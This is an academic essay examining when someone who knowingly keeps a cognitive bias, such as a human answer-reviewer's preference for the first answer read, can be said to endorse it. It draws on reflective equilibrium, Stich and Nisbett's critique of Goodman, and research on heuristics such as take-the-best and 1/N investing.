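Berto and Chitra stand by beliefs they judge to be irrational, so calling a belief irrational is different from disowning it. A reviewer might learn in a training course that first impressions are never good reasons, but think from experience that they usually lead her to the better answer. Like Chitra, she would call her habit of relying on them irrational and trust it anyway, which is close to endorsing it. A reviewer who thinks the habit makes her verdicts less accurate is more like Anya.

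Some philosophers defend level-splitting even for people like Sam. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* describes an argument by Maria Lasonen-Aarnio. Suppose Sam's clues prove that Lucy did it. Rationality seems to require people to believe what their evidence proves, so if Alex's warning obliges Sam to suspend judgment, he is rationally required to break a rational requirement. Adding an exception to the rule doesn't help, because another warning could cast doubt on whether he applied the amended rule correctly, and the same is true of any further rule. Lasonen-Aarnio concludes that such warnings do not defeat the original belief, although they may still change what Sam should think about his own reasoning.

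Brian Weatherson gives a moral example, retold by Leon, in which a student hears excellent arguments from a Kantian professor that lying is always wrong. When a murderer asks where her roommate is, she lies, and she is right to. Coates argues more generally in *Rational Epistemic Akrasia* that someone can have enough evidence both for a belief and for judging that belief irrational.

If these philosophers are right, someone can keep a belief she judges to be unsupported without failing at anything or approving of her reasoning. On their view, Sam should keep his belief about Lucy while still thinking badly of how he reasons at night.

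### A belief as an answer to a question

Pamela Hieronymi and T. M. Scanlon give a reason to think that people can't disown their beliefs so easily. On Hieronymi's account, if the reviewer believes that the first answer is better, she has settled the question of which answer is better. The belief is her verdict, and others can ask her to defend it. Her bias may explain how she reached the verdict, but it is no reason to think that the first answer is better. Scanlon likewise distinguishes beliefs from states like hunger, because beliefs are supposed to respond to a person's judgments about reasons.

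Hieronymi's view weakens any excuse the reviewer might take from Owens. Hieronymi agrees that people can't believe things at will, but she doesn't think their beliefs merely happen to them. They revise a belief by reconsidering the question it answers. So even if the reviewer never chose to believe that the first answer was better, it is still what she thinks.

She could reply that she endorses the conclusion but not the method. Sometimes this is clearly right. If she can point to a factual error in the second answer, she has a good reason for her verdict that doesn't depend on the order in which she read the answers. The reply is less convincing when she can say only that the first answer struck her as better, because she is then relying on an impression she knows is biased.

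A person can rely on a faulty impression without approving of the fault. Someone whose bathroom scales read a kilogram too heavy can keep using them and subtract a kilogram. The reviewer can't correct individual verdicts this way, because she doesn't know which ones the order determined, but she can be less confident in each one. She can then stand by a verdict without endorsing the bias. If she is instead as confident as she would be without the bias, her claim to have disowned it is hard to believe. The people Hansen and colleagues studied, who acknowledged using a biased strategy and still claimed to be objective, seem to be in this position.

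Grajner and Schmidt raise a related objection in *Defending the Enkratic Requirement*. They argue that someone who justifiably believes something also has a belief about the evidence that supports it, so she contradicts herself if she judges that she has no such evidence. But the reviewer can avoid this contradiction by thinking that the wording of the two answers supports her verdict, while regretting that the order in which she read them also influenced her.

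The distinction between conclusion and method doesn't hold for overconfidence. Someone may know that she is wrong about one time in five when she feels sure, as were the people in the research Stich reviews, and still say she is completely certain of an answer. She can't accept the conclusion and reject the bias, because the bias is her excessive certainty. Either she isn't completely certain, or she hasn't applied what she knows about her error rate to this answer.

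Even so, Hieronymi's argument doesn't show that keeping a bias amounts to endorsing it. The reviewer has answered two questions, deciding that the first answer is better and that order shouldn't matter. Both judgments are hers, and the one about order is her verdict on the bias. Scanlon also allows that people can believe against their better judgment. He describes someone who knows that a supposed friend is an artful deceiver but, charmed by the friend's warmth in person, finds himself thinking that the man can be relied on after all.

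### Aliefs and disavowed biases

Some biases may not involve an answer to any question. The philosopher Tamar Gendler introduced the word "alief" in 2008 for an automatic, associative response that can conflict with what a person believes. One of her examples is the Skywalk, a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon. Visitors believe that it will hold them, or they wouldn't step onto it, but many tremble as they do. They have an alief that they are in danger. They didn't reach it by weighing evidence, so they have no conclusion to defend, and trembling on every visit doesn't mean that they endorse it.

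Leon mentions a similar idea from Neil Levy, who argues that people who seem to believe something akratically are often mistaken about believing it. They are instead in an indistinct state that Levy calls "beliefy".

The reviewer's pull towards the first answer might begin as an alief, like the fear of a visitor to the Skywalk who wouldn't tell the engineers that the glass is about to break. But by the time the reviewer submits the form, she has usually formed an opinion she would defend with reasons, and she has passed it on for other people to use.

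Implicit bias is harder to classify. A recruiter may sincerely reject the idea that men make better engineers and still give higher marks to CVs with men's names on them. The philosopher Angela Smith argues that people are responsible for attitudes that reflect their evaluative judgments, even when they disavow them and never chose them. On this view, if the recruiter's marks reflect a low opinion of women's ability, she is responsible for it, whatever she says she believes. Levy replies that implicit attitudes are too patchy to count as someone's view of the world, because they respond to only some evidence and people often fail to draw even simple conclusions from them.

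Levy seems closer to the truth about endorsement, but the recruiter is still responsible for her marks. The philosopher Robin Zheng separates what an action reveals about a person from the burdens others can fairly ask her to take on because of it. Someone who carelessly dents a borrowed car has to pay for the repair even though she doesn't approve of the damage. Similarly, the marks may reveal little about what the recruiter values, but her employer can still expect her to correct them.

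Her response to a remedy may reveal more. Suppose a colleague offers to remove the names before she reads the CVs, without inconveniencing her. If she accepts, she treats the association as a fault. If she refuses, it is harder to believe that she disowns it, though she may just doubt the evidence that she is biased. She might also refuse without being able to say why. Her choice then conflicts with her stated principles, and she may not know what she endorses until she works out which to change.

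## The view that endorsement is what survives reflection

The recruiter's and the reviewer's principles both conflict with their choices. The philosopher Nelson Goodman proposed a way of settling such conflicts in *The New Riddle of Induction*, a chapter of a 1955 book. On the view developed from his proposal, a person endorses whatever she would still accept after bringing her rules and her practice into agreement. Until she has done that, knowingly keeping a bias is little evidence of whether she endorses it.

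Goodman was answering David Hume, who had asked what justifies people in believing that bread will nourish them tomorrow because it always has. Goodman started with deduction, where people justify a particular inference by showing that it follows valid rules, and justify the rules by showing that they fit the deductions people make and accept. People amend a rule if it leads to a conclusion they can't accept, and reject a conclusion if it breaks a rule they won't amend. Goodman conceded that this looks circular but thought the circle was virtuous, because agreement between rules and inferences is all the justification that either needs. He treated induction the same way, so the belief about bread is justified if it follows rules that fit the predictions people accept on reflection.

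The political philosopher John Rawls applied the method to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called the agreement it aims at reflective equilibrium. He asked for more than Goodman had. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s *Reflective Equilibrium*, someone who only corrects irregularities in her existing opinions reaches a narrow equilibrium. To reach a wide one, she must also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from fields such as psychology and economics, and be ready to give up opinions she started with. Rawls doubted that anyone could complete this process. He also started only from "considered judgments", which people make when they are well informed and calm and have nothing to gain from the answer.

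### How the reviewer could settle the conflict

The reviewer accepts the rule that order shouldn't matter, but she chose the first answer 580 times in 1,000. She can change her practice by reading every pair twice, and then she no longer has a bias to endorse.

She can instead revise the rule. Suppose she reflects that real users see only one answer, so her reaction to the first answer she reads, before she can compare it with another, is closest to theirs. She decides that first impressions should carry extra weight. Her rule and her habit now agree, and on this view she endorses the habit. But she no longer considers it a bias, although the developer may. A person in equilibrium cannot approve of reasoning she thinks is mistaken, because she would still have to reconcile her approval with her disapproval.

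Or she can leave the rule and the habit in conflict. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* quotes David Lewis, who thought that people haven't reached a real equilibrium if their official theories conflict with what they can't help thinking "outside the philosophy room". He would presumably have said this about Chitra, who trusts her sandwich while accepting a theory that makes her trust irrational. It also applies to a reviewer who affirms the rule in training sessions and forgets it at her desk. She hasn't endorsed the bias, however long she keeps it. Frankfurt would disagree, at least about the reviewer who thinks over her statistics for an evening and isn't bothered by them. He would say she has accepted the habit, whereas on this view she would first have to give up the rule it breaks.

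The reviewer who is saving effort still thinks that order shouldn't affect which answer wins, but she also thinks that a fair verdict is worth only a limited amount of work. Reading each pair once fits her rule about work, so she can endorse keeping the bias even though her verdicts still break her rule about order. But Rawls might not let her judgment about work into the process of reflection, because she gains free time by reaching it.

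A conflict like the reviewer's is easy to miss. Goodman pictured people testing a rule against particular inferences and rejecting any inference that breaks it. But no single verdict of hers visibly breaks the rule about order. She could go back over all 1,000 comparisons, stand by the rule and every verdict, and seem to be in narrow equilibrium. The conflict is visible only in the total. A wide equilibrium has to take the total into account because it is evidence about her psychology. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* suggests that people who learn about order effects in this way can compensate for them.

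That may be optimistic. The same entry describes a 2015 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, who found that order and framing affected professional philosophers' judgments, and that neither reflection nor expertise on the topic reduced the effects. If the reviewer reflects on whether order should matter, her conclusion may depend on which side's argument she reads first.

She might also revise the rule merely to suit the habit. Norman Daniels, who developed the wide version of Rawls's method, requires background theories to have some support independent of the judgments they are meant to back up. If the reviewer's only evidence for trusting first impressions is that the first answer usually strikes her as better, her new rule gives her verdicts no support they didn't already have. Her rule would have independent support if she compared her verdicts with users' ratings and found that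 her first impressions predicted those ratings well. She could be equally sincere either way, so Daniels's requirement affects how good her reasons are more than whether she endorses the habit.

### Cohen's defence of human reasoning

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen used reflective equilibrium to argue that no experiment could show people's underlying ability to reason to be faulty. The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* (1981) published his article with commentaries by many of the people he was criticising, including Kahneman and Tversky. Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, sets out the argument in roughly these steps:

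1. Philosophers work out how people ought to reason by collecting intuitions, meaning people's immediate and untutored inclinations to judge that a piece of reasoning is right or wrong. They look for the simplest principles that fit most of these intuitions.
2. Psychologists who want to describe people's competence, the rules of reasoning in their heads, have to use the same intuitions in the same way.
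3. Both groups therefore arrive at the same principles.
4. So people's competence always matches the norms, and any errors they make in experiments are errors of performance, like slips of the tongue.

If psychologists did find people with a different competence, Cohen thought, those people's intuitions would be a reason to revise the norms.

Some experiments fit Cohen's view quite well. Peter Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird asked people which of four cards they must turn over to test a rule, such as that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is the vowel and the odd number. People do very badly at such puzzles, and only five of 128 university students solved one version. But when the rule was that a sealed envelope must have a fivepenny stamp on it, 22 out of 24 people got it right. Cohen could say that they had the right rule all along and that the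 abstract cards stopped them from using it. He would have more trouble explaining the people who insisted that they needed to see only one card, even after they had turned over another and seen that it proved the rule false.

Cohen's argument makes the reviewer's bias look like something that happens to her reasoning. On reflection she judges that order shouldn't matter, so Cohen would say this judgment expresses her competence and treat the 580 as a long series of slips. This is convincing because her intuition opposes her habit. But Henry Coppée taught the gambler's fallacy in his logic textbook when he was neither distracted nor tired, and his intuition supported it. Cohen would have to treat that intuition as a stray exception, which his method allows, or let it count towards the norm.

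Stich objects that Cohen assumes everyone has the same competence. French and English speakers have different rules of grammar in their heads, and people may well differ in their rules of reasoning too. If they do, Cohen's method yields several sets of norms and no way to choose among them. Cohen could say that each person's norms are right for that person, or that the majority's are right for everyone. Stich rejects both replies. He points out that most people probably ignore regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme cases to be followed by less extreme ones, and that it would be absurd to conclude that ignoring it is correct.

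### Three fallacies that people seem to accept

Stich had made a similar case against Goodman a few years earlier, with the psychologist Richard Nisbett. In *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning* (1980), they argue that plainly bad rules pass Goodman's test, and they give three examples.

The first is the gambler's fallacy. The chance of throwing a six with a fair die is one in six however many throws have missed, but a gambler who has lost all evening on one number may keep backing it because he thinks it is "due". Stich and Nisbett see no reason to think he would reject the rule behind his bets if someone stated it to him. Coppée, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, stated the rule himself in his book. Stich and Nisbett suggest that people may apply a good rule where it doesn't hold, since the longer someone has waited for a lift, the more likely it is to arrive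 in the next few seconds.

Their next example concerns regression to the mean. When both parents are at the 95th percentile for height, their children will average below it, because parents' height predicts children's height imperfectly. Most people expect the children to average about the 95th percentile too. The same is true of IQ and school grades. If IQ and grades had a correlation of 0.5 and both followed a bell curve, pupils at the 95th percentile for IQ would average only about the 79th percentile for grades. Kahneman and Tversky found that most people have little or no grasp of this. When asked what principle they were using, people gave rules that ignored regression.

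The last example is about judging whether a treatment works. Researchers gave people figures like these:

| | Cured | Not cured | Cure rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Treatment | 581 | 83 | 87.5% |
| No treatment | 287 | 41 | 87.5% |

The treatment makes no difference, since 581 of 664 patients recovered with it and 287 of 328 recovered without it. Both rates are 87.5%, though the original table doesn't show them. Many people still conclude that the treatment helps. Some reason that many treated patients recovered. Others also consider the 83 treated patients who did not recover, and reason that most treated patients did. Both groups ignore the untreated patients, and both are prepared to defend the rule they seem to be using, that when one event often follows another, the earlier event makes the later one more likely.

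According to Stich and Nisbett, all three rules are in reflective equilibrium for the people who use them. Goodman would therefore have to call the rules justified, along with every inference that follows them.

Stich and Nisbett admit that they have less evidence that people accept these rules than that people use them. Psychologists had asked people for their rules in the studies of regression and treatment, but for the gambler's fallacy Stich and Nisbett rely mainly on anecdote and one Victorian textbook. *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity* (Stich 1988) depends less on the experiments. It argues that if Goodman is explaining what "justified" means, the possibility that someone could reflect on the gambler's fallacy and accept it is enough to refute his account, because most people would still refuse to call that person's bets justified.

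### Teaching a fallacy and removing one

Stich and Nisbett imagine a defender of Goodman who replies that people who accept the gambler's fallacy haven't reflected enough. On this view, a rule is in stable equilibrium only if it would survive comparison with the other rules and beliefs a person has or could acquire. The defender says a little teaching would get rid of the fallacy.

They agree that teaching often works. They ask the gambler whether past throws of the dice have any causal effect on future ones, and he says no. They then ask how a run of misses could make a hit more likely without such an effect. He has no answer, and is usually ready to accept that each throw is independent of the last.

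But Stich and Nisbett also tried to persuade people who rejected the gambler's fallacy to accept it. They told them that a fair coin should produce about as many heads as tails in the long run, so a long streak of heads must be followed by extra tails to restore the balance. A few people began to doubt themselves. Stich and Nisbett stopped there for moral reasons, but were confident that professors could often convert students who knew no statistics. They also suspected that some false rules would be easier to teach than true ones, and harder to dislodge afterwards, because true principles like regression to the mean are so counterintuitive.

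The reply to their argument for the fallacy is that the proportion of heads can approach half without any extra tails. If a coin lands heads ten times in a row and then lands heads on half of the next 1,000 throws, it will have landed heads 510 times in 1,010, or 50.5 per cent of the time. The ten early heads matter less as the number of throws grows. Someone who heard both arguments and this reply would probably keep the correct rule. So the experiment, in which people heard only one side, is weak evidence about what people would conclude after thorough reflection. It is better evidence about ordinary reflection, since most people don't hear every argument before they make up their minds.

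The reviewer could also be trained either to reject her bias or to keep it. One trainer might show her that order decided about 80 of her verdicts, and another might tell her that experienced judges trust their first impressions. If she would agree with whichever trainer she had, we can learn little from her answer about what she endorsed before the training.

The imagined defender could also insist that the gambler's fallacy is justified for people who accept it, because they have no higher standard to appeal to. Stich and Nisbett find this bizarre. Stich later wrote that he had heard people take this view in conversation but knew of no one who had defended it in print.

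### Experts and the cognitive rebel

Stich and Nisbett answer that the gambler does have a higher authority to consult, because he could ask an expert. Educated people defer to experts about paintings, plane crashes and theorems, and usually they should. So perhaps a rule is justified when it fits the reflective practice of the relevant experts, whatever the person using it thinks. None of the three fallacies would be justified by that standard.

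They then reject this proposal too, because of a person they call the cognitive rebel, who has thought carefully about a rule and considers it justified. He knows that the recognised experts reject the rule and thinks they are wrong. He may be foolish, but he isn't contradicting himself. If "justified" meant "accepted by the experts", he would be saying that the experts both accept the rule and don't.

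Stich and Nisbett's final account of justification therefore depends on who is speaking. When someone calls a rule justified, she means that it fits the reflective practice of whichever person or group she thinks appropriate. For most people that group is the recognised experts, though a rebel who rejects the experts means his own practice. Stich and Nisbett accept that some disagreements over whose practice counts have no rational resolution, and compare them to political disputes decided by social power, personal style and historical accident.

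Earl Conee and Richard Feldman (1983), in *Stich and Nisbett on Justifying Inference Rules*, reply that this account is open to much the same objections as the accounts it was meant to replace. Stich later described their example of a group that takes a charismatic but deranged guru as its expert. The followers can correctly call the guru's wildest rules justified, in Stich and Nisbett's sense, but it would be absurd to call them rational for using those rules. Stich accepted the criticism and added that real experts, influenced by ideology or drugs, could also endorse a crazy rule, and that a wide equilibrium could contain one too. He suspected that bringing in people's philosophical convictions would make crazy rules more likely.

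The rebel may not help to define justification, but he is a very clear case of endorsement. Suppose a reviewer knows from the research on order effects that specialists regard them as errors, but thinks the specialists have misunderstood what her job is for. She knows that her reasoning is biased by their norm, but she approves of it by her own. Her approval explains why she keeps the bias, without any appeal to inertia, tiredness or weakness of will.

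Most people defer to experts rather than rebel. According to Stich, many educated people find regression to the mean counterintuitive at first but come to distrust their intuition when they learn that statisticians accept the principle. They may still feel that tall parents should have equally tall children, but in a wide equilibrium their belief that statisticians know better also counts, and it can outweigh the feeling. A reviewer who defers in this way about order has accepted the rule that her habit breaks, even if she couldn't defend the rule herself.

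### Endorsed without being justified

Goodman's critics and defenders were arguing about whether equilibrium justifies a rule, which is a separate question from whether it shows that a person endorses the rule. Stich and Nisbett's gambler is a counterexample to Goodman only if he really does accept his bad rule on reflection. So their evidence that people accept fallacies in this way counts against equilibrium as a source of justification, but supports the claim that people can sincerely endorse a bias.

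Rawls described reflective equilibrium as "a kind of psychology". In the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s earlier *Reflective Equilibrium*, Daniels compares the narrow version to working out a person's grammar. A linguist who has found the rules behind someone's speech doesn't ask whether the speaker ought to have them. Scanlon defends the method as a way of justifying moral views, but he holds that a person can be well informed, search conscientiously for equilibrium and still not be justified in accepting the principles she ends up with. On his account, to judge whether she is justified, others have to look at the judgments she started from and the choices she made along the way.

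Defenders of this view still have to say how much reflection an endorsement must survive. If it must survive all the reflection a person could possibly do, hardly anyone can know what she endorses. Stich imagines asking whether someone would keep a rule after thinking through all her views on knowledge and metaphysics, and answers, "Well, God knows." Anyone who hopes to train an AI on what people would value after ideal reflection faces the same uncertainty. There may not be a single answer, since Rawls allowed that one person might reach different equilibria depending on how her reflection went.

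Ideal reflection might also change her completely. Rawls thought that a person's sense of justice could change radically, and someone who would become a follower of Nietzsche after reading every argument doesn't endorse Nietzsche's views today. Likewise, Coppée endorsed the gambler's fallacy when he put it in his textbook, even if a short conversation about causes would have changed his mind.

It therefore makes more sense to tie endorsement to the reflection a person has actually done. The reviewer endorses her habit if she has seen that it conflicts with her rule, thought about the conflict, and settled it by changing the rule. A claim about what she would conclude after further thought is a prediction about what she will come to endorse. The drawback of this version is that it leaves most people with no settled attitude towards most of their biases. But that is probably accurate, and it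 avoids crediting them with approval they have never given.

### Whose standards survive

Stich's 1988 paper raises the wider problem that people may acquire both their ways of reasoning and their standards for judging reasoning from the culture around them, much as they acquire a language. He cites fieldwork by Barry Hallen and J. O. Sodipo among the Yoruba of West Africa, who reportedly distinguish what a person has witnessed from what she has inferred or heard from others, rather than knowledge from true belief as English speakers do. Most of what English speakers call scientific knowledge would then count as inferred or heard from others. Stich calls such evidence intriguing but hard to interpret.

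Suppose two cultures reason differently and each meets its own standards. Both are in equilibrium, but this gives neither a reason to think its way of reasoning is better. Stich concludes that an analysis of what "justified" means in English can't tell people how to reason, unless they happen to value inherited standards for their own sake. He would rather ask whether a way of reasoning produces more widely valued things, such as true beliefs, accurate predictions, power over nature or happiness.

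A defender of wide equilibrium could reply that these values must be part of the process too. Someone who must choose between a habit that makes her happier and one that makes her more accurate will weigh general principles against particular cases, as Rawls recommended. Critics complain that a method that can accommodate every objection in this way is nearly empty. Scanlon thinks this charge is largely correct but less damaging than it sounds, because people using the method still may not declare a class of judgments justified, or exclude it, before the weighing begins.

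The reviewer may have learned both her reading habits and her rule about order from the people who trained her. If she makes the two agree, she will know what she stands by, but not whether her verdicts are any good. To find that out, she would have to check something outside her own opinions, such as whether the answers she picks contain fewer errors or serve users better, and how much a second reading would improve her verdicts.

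## The view that a kept heuristic is endorsed for how well it works

Someone who checks her reasoning against results may find that the biased way does better than the unbiased one, which gives her a good reason to keep it. In psychology, a heuristic is a quick method that ignores some of the available information. On the view drawn from research on ecological rationality, many people who keep a so-called bias endorse a heuristic because it suits the environment where they use it, and put up with the errors it causes.

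Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) argue in *Homo Heuristicus* that a shortcut can be more accurate than a fuller method, even when gathering information and thinking take no effort. One of their examples is take-the-best, a rule for guessing which of two things scores higher, such as which of two cities has more people. Someone using it checks clues one at a time, starting with the one that has been right most often. She bases her guess on the first clue on which the cities differ, such as whether they have a football team in the top league, and ignores the rest.

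Researchers compared take-the-best with multiple regression, a standard statistical method for weighing evidence, on 20 sets of real data. Take-the-best used an average of 2.4 clues, compared with 7.7 for regression. Regression fitted the known cases better, but take-the-best was better at predicting new ones. Experienced decision theorists had expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

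### How a biased method can be more accurate

Gigerenzer and Brighton explain such results with a formula from statistics:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Suppose someone estimates a quantity from a small sample. In this formula, bias is the gap between the true value and the average estimate her method would give over all the samples she might have drawn. Variance measures how widely those estimates scatter around their average. Noise is whatever no method could predict. A flexible method tends to have little bias, but it also fits chance features of the sample, which increases its variance.

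A baker, for example, wants to know how many loaves she sells on an average Saturday. The true figure is 43, and there is no noise because she is estimating an average, not one day's sales. She could use the mean of her last few Saturdays. Her estimates would be right on average but would vary with the Saturdays she used, with a variance of 9. With no bias or noise, the expected squared error is also 9.

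Or she could work out the same mean and move it a third of the way towards 40, the number her father always baked. These estimates average 42, so they have a bias of one loaf, but they scatter only two-thirds as widely, which cuts the variance to 4. The expected squared error is 1 + 4 = 5, which is lower than that of the mean alone.

Then a new housing estate fills up nearby and average sales rise to 49. The biased method now gives 46 on average, so its bias is 3 and its error is 9 + 4 = 13. The plain mean still has an error of 9 if sales vary as much as before. The baker is following the same rule, but it is now less accurate than the plain mean, because it is more accurate only when true average sales are within about 6.7 loaves of 40.

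Before the housing estate, the baker would refuse a free and effortless cure that simply removed the pull towards 40, because her estimates would get worse. So she approves of her way of reasoning rather than merely tolerating it, even though it is biased, at least by the norm that an estimate should be right on average. She prefers the norm that an estimate should be as close as possible to the true figure. She doesn't approve of being a loaf short, though, and if someone told her the true figure she would use it.

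The reviewer can't defend her habit in this way. Moving an estimate towards 40 helps because 40 is close to the truth, but a coin toss decides which answer she reads first, so the order is unrelated to the answers' quality. She may have picked up the habit somewhere it works, such as a page of search results, where the best item is often at the top.

### Dividing money equally

Investors face the same problem as the baker, with more at stake. In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz worked out how to divide money among assets for the best balance of average return and risk. To use his method, an investor must estimate each asset's average return and how the assets move together, usually from five or ten years of monthly data. A shortcut, known as 1/N, is to put the same amount into each of the N assets. According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, Markowitz used it for his own retirement savings.

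DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006), in *1/N*, compared 1/N with Markowitz's method using the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by how much that return varies. For a portfolio of US industrial sectors, 1/N had a monthly ratio of 0.1876. Markowitz's method would have achieved 0.3848 for an investor who knew the whole record in advance, but it achieved only 0.0794 for one who had to estimate from past data and then invest in the following month.

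Small estimation errors are the main reason Markowitz's method performs poorly. Suppose two assets both return 8 per cent a year on average, are equally risky and move almost exactly together, so the best split is half and half. If an investor wrongly estimates one return at 9 per cent, the method tells her to put 635 per cent of her money into that asset and bet 535 per cent against the other. DeMiguel and colleagues calculate that with 50 assets she would need more than 6,000 months of data, or 500 years, before the method could be expected to beat 1/N. In the published version, *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), none of 14 optimising models consistently beat 1/N across seven datasets.

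Gigerenzer has retold this as a success for simple rules. Collins replies in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy* that the underlying research is less clear-cut. DeMiguel and colleagues say they use 1/N as a benchmark and don't recommend it. They expect optimising to do better when the investor has a long record of past returns, few assets and a lot to gain from getting the weights right. On one dataset, Markowitz's method did significantly better than 1/N once they ruled out bets against assets.

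Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the comparison with data up to 2023. Again no strategy beat 1/N everywhere, but more of them beat it somewhere, which they attribute to more volatile markets. The winner also changed from one dataset to another, as these monthly Sharpe ratios show:

| Investments | Source | 1/N | Markowitz's method |
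|---|---|---:|---:|
| US sectors | DeMiguel and colleagues | 0.1876 | 0.0794 |
| US portfolios sorted mainly by company size and value | DeMiguel and colleagues | 0.1753 | −0.0031 |
| US industries | Gelmini and Uberti | 0.2205 | 0.0647 |
| US portfolios sorted mainly by company size and value | Gelmini and Uberti | 0.1942 | 0.4215 |

In the last row, the optimised portfolio's ratio is more than twice that of 1/N. The data are an updated version of a set on which the optimised portfolio had earlier done no better than a risk-free investment. But Gelmini and Uberti also calculated the risk-free return that an investor would accept in place of each portfolio, and by that measure 1/N did better on the same data, at 0.80 per cent a month compared with 0.34 for the optimised portfolio. An investor who says she keeps 1/N because it works therefore has to specify the assets, the period and the measure.

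She should also be wary of a favourable test on a handful of datasets. Li's *Sample Selection Bias and 1/N* compares 1/N with 13 methods that researchers had claimed were better, using many datasets so that the result doesn't depend on a lucky choice of a few.

Specialists can also use the idea behind 1/N without following the rule. *Optimal Portfolio Size* (2025) describes a procedure in which an investor first picks a strategy, which may mix equal division with optimised portfolios, then calculates how many of the available assets to hold, and finally chooses which ones. She deliberately ignores some of her options, as Gigerenzer and Brighton would advise, but she calculates how many to ignore.

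### Counting the cost of thinking

Gigerenzer and Brighton's argument would hold even if thinking were free. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, add its cost. On their account, the best heuristic is whichever one, among those a person's brain can carry out, has the highest value by this formula:

value = expected utility of the result − expected cost of the time and mental resources used

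Correcting a bias takes time and attention that the person could have used for something else. Suppose the reviewer takes three minutes over a pair. A second reading of all 1,000 pairs would take her 50 hours and correct at most 80 verdicts, so each correction would take at least 37 minutes. If she could judge 1,000 new pairs in that time, and the developer would rather have those than the corrections, then reading each pair once is resource-rational.

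The formula can also account for some odd-looking habits. Suppose that one of two buttons pays out on each turn, the left one 70 per cent of the time. Someone who always presses left wins about 70 times in 100, but people tend to press left on only about 70 per cent of turns, and so win about 58 times. Lieder and Griffiths describe a 2014 analysis by Edward Vul and colleagues in which a person decides by imagining what will happen and acting on the result. If she imagines only one outcome each time, she will press left on about 70 per cent of turns. Vul and colleagues calculated that imagining one outcome is best when acting takes no more than three times as long as imagining, and that the best number of outcomes to imagine rises with the stakes. In experiments, people do press the better button more consistently when there is more money to win.

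This is a weaker kind of endorsement than the baker's, since the baker would turn down even a cure with no drawbacks. Someone who presses the worse button because thinking takes time would gladly accept such a cure, so she endorses keeping her bias but not the bias itself.

Lieder and Griffiths suggest redefining "cognitive bias" as a departure from resource rationality rather than from logic or probability theory. Under that definition, the reviewer who is saving effort would have no bias, if she has calculated correctly. That settles whether to criticise her, but she would still choose the first answer 580 times in 1,000, and a developer who needs verdicts that don't depend on order would still have to deal with that.

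### Having a good method and having a reason for it

A method can suit its environment without its user knowing why. Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution, childhood development and learning have mostly worked out the best heuristics already, and that people rely on the result rather than working them out for themselves. Gigerenzer and Brighton give the example of a fielder running to catch a high ball, who fixes his gaze on it and adjusts his speed so that the angle of his gaze stays constant. He ends up where the ball comes down, though he may be unable to say how he did it. He would probably stand by the method if someone described it to him, but until then he can hardly have endorsed it for its merits.

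The same is true of many investors. DeMiguel and colleagues cite research showing that people often divide their savings equally among the funds on offer, and presumably few of them have heard of estimation error. An investor who splits her money equally because it is the first idea she has ends up with the same portfolio as one who has read the research, but only the second endorses 1/N for how well it works.

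It is also uncertain how many people use the heuristics that Gigerenzer and Brighton defend. They see evidence that a majority do, but *Homo heuristicus Outnumbered* (2011) disputes both their arguments and their reanalysis of the data. If someone doesn't follow a heuristic such as take-the-best, its accuracy doesn't justify whatever she does instead.

In *Strategic Reliabilism*, the philosophers Michael Bishop and J. D. Trout (2008) evaluate reasoning by how a person came by her method as well as how good it is. They hold that excellent reasoning is reliable across many situations, easy enough for the person to carry out, and directed at questions that matter. They measure reliability by the share of true judgments a method gives on the problems its user can expect to meet. But a reliable method doesn't count as excellent reasoning if the person arrived at it by wishful thinking or through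 a brain injury. She must have acquired it in a way that tends to produce reliable methods, such as careful reflection or normal development.

Bishop and Trout hope that psychologists will eventually be able to tell people which of their ways of reasoning to leave alone. They would list two kinds, those that nobody can change and those so good that nobody should try to change them. This is sensible advice, since there is no point in working on either kind. But the list is a poor guide to what a person endorses, because she may hate a habit that she can't change.

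Whether a method works well depends on what it is supposed to achieve. Bishop and Trout quote an objection from Stich, who cites research by Shelley Taylor and colleagues which found that unrealistically optimistic patients with HIV coped better and that their infection progressed more slowly. Stich concludes that in some areas good reasoning may be unreliable reasoning. Bishop and Trout answer that true beliefs usually help people but don't always, and that a patient can have a strong reason to stay optimistic which is not a reason to think her optimism is accurate. If she knows this and still values her optimism, she endorses something that is a bias when judged by accuracy.

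### Where the defence stops

Bishop and Trout also explain how someone can keep a method without trusting it everywhere. People's colour vision is generally reliable but gets worse under artificial light. Since they can tell what kind of light they are in, they can trust their eyes outdoors and be more careful in a shop. Restricting a method in this way makes it more reliable but harder to use, because the person has to check each time whether it applies.

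The fielder has to do something similar, because keeping the angle of his gaze constant fails when the batter has only just hit the ball. At first he has to adjust his speed so that the ball seems to rise at a constant rate, then switch to the constant angle once it is high in the air.

So someone who endorses a method for how well it works endorses it for certain conditions. An investor might say, "I divide my money equally because ten years of data can't tell me which of these fifty funds is better." Others can check that reason, and it implies that she would reconsider if she had three funds and a century of data. If she still divided equally then, she couldn't appeal to the research on fifty funds. Likewise, the baker's good reason for her rule when she sold 43 loaves no longer holds at 49, though she may need several Saturdays to find that out.

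Gigerenzer and Brighton built an artificial environment in which take-the-best was unbiased but still did worse than a more elaborate version of itself, because its variance was higher. They say that a heuristic's accuracy always depends on the environment, so no heuristic is good or bad in itself. Anyone who uses their work to excuse a bias without saying where it is supposed to help is claiming more than Gigerenzer and Brighton do.

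### Whether the defence can excuse anything

In December 1980, a month after Ronald Reagan's election, Tversky and Kahneman asked 93 people to rank some events by how likely they were in the coming year. Stich reports that 68 per cent thought Reagan was more likely to both support unwed mothers and cut aid to local government than to support unwed mothers. Doing both can't be more likely, because it includes supporting unwed mothers.

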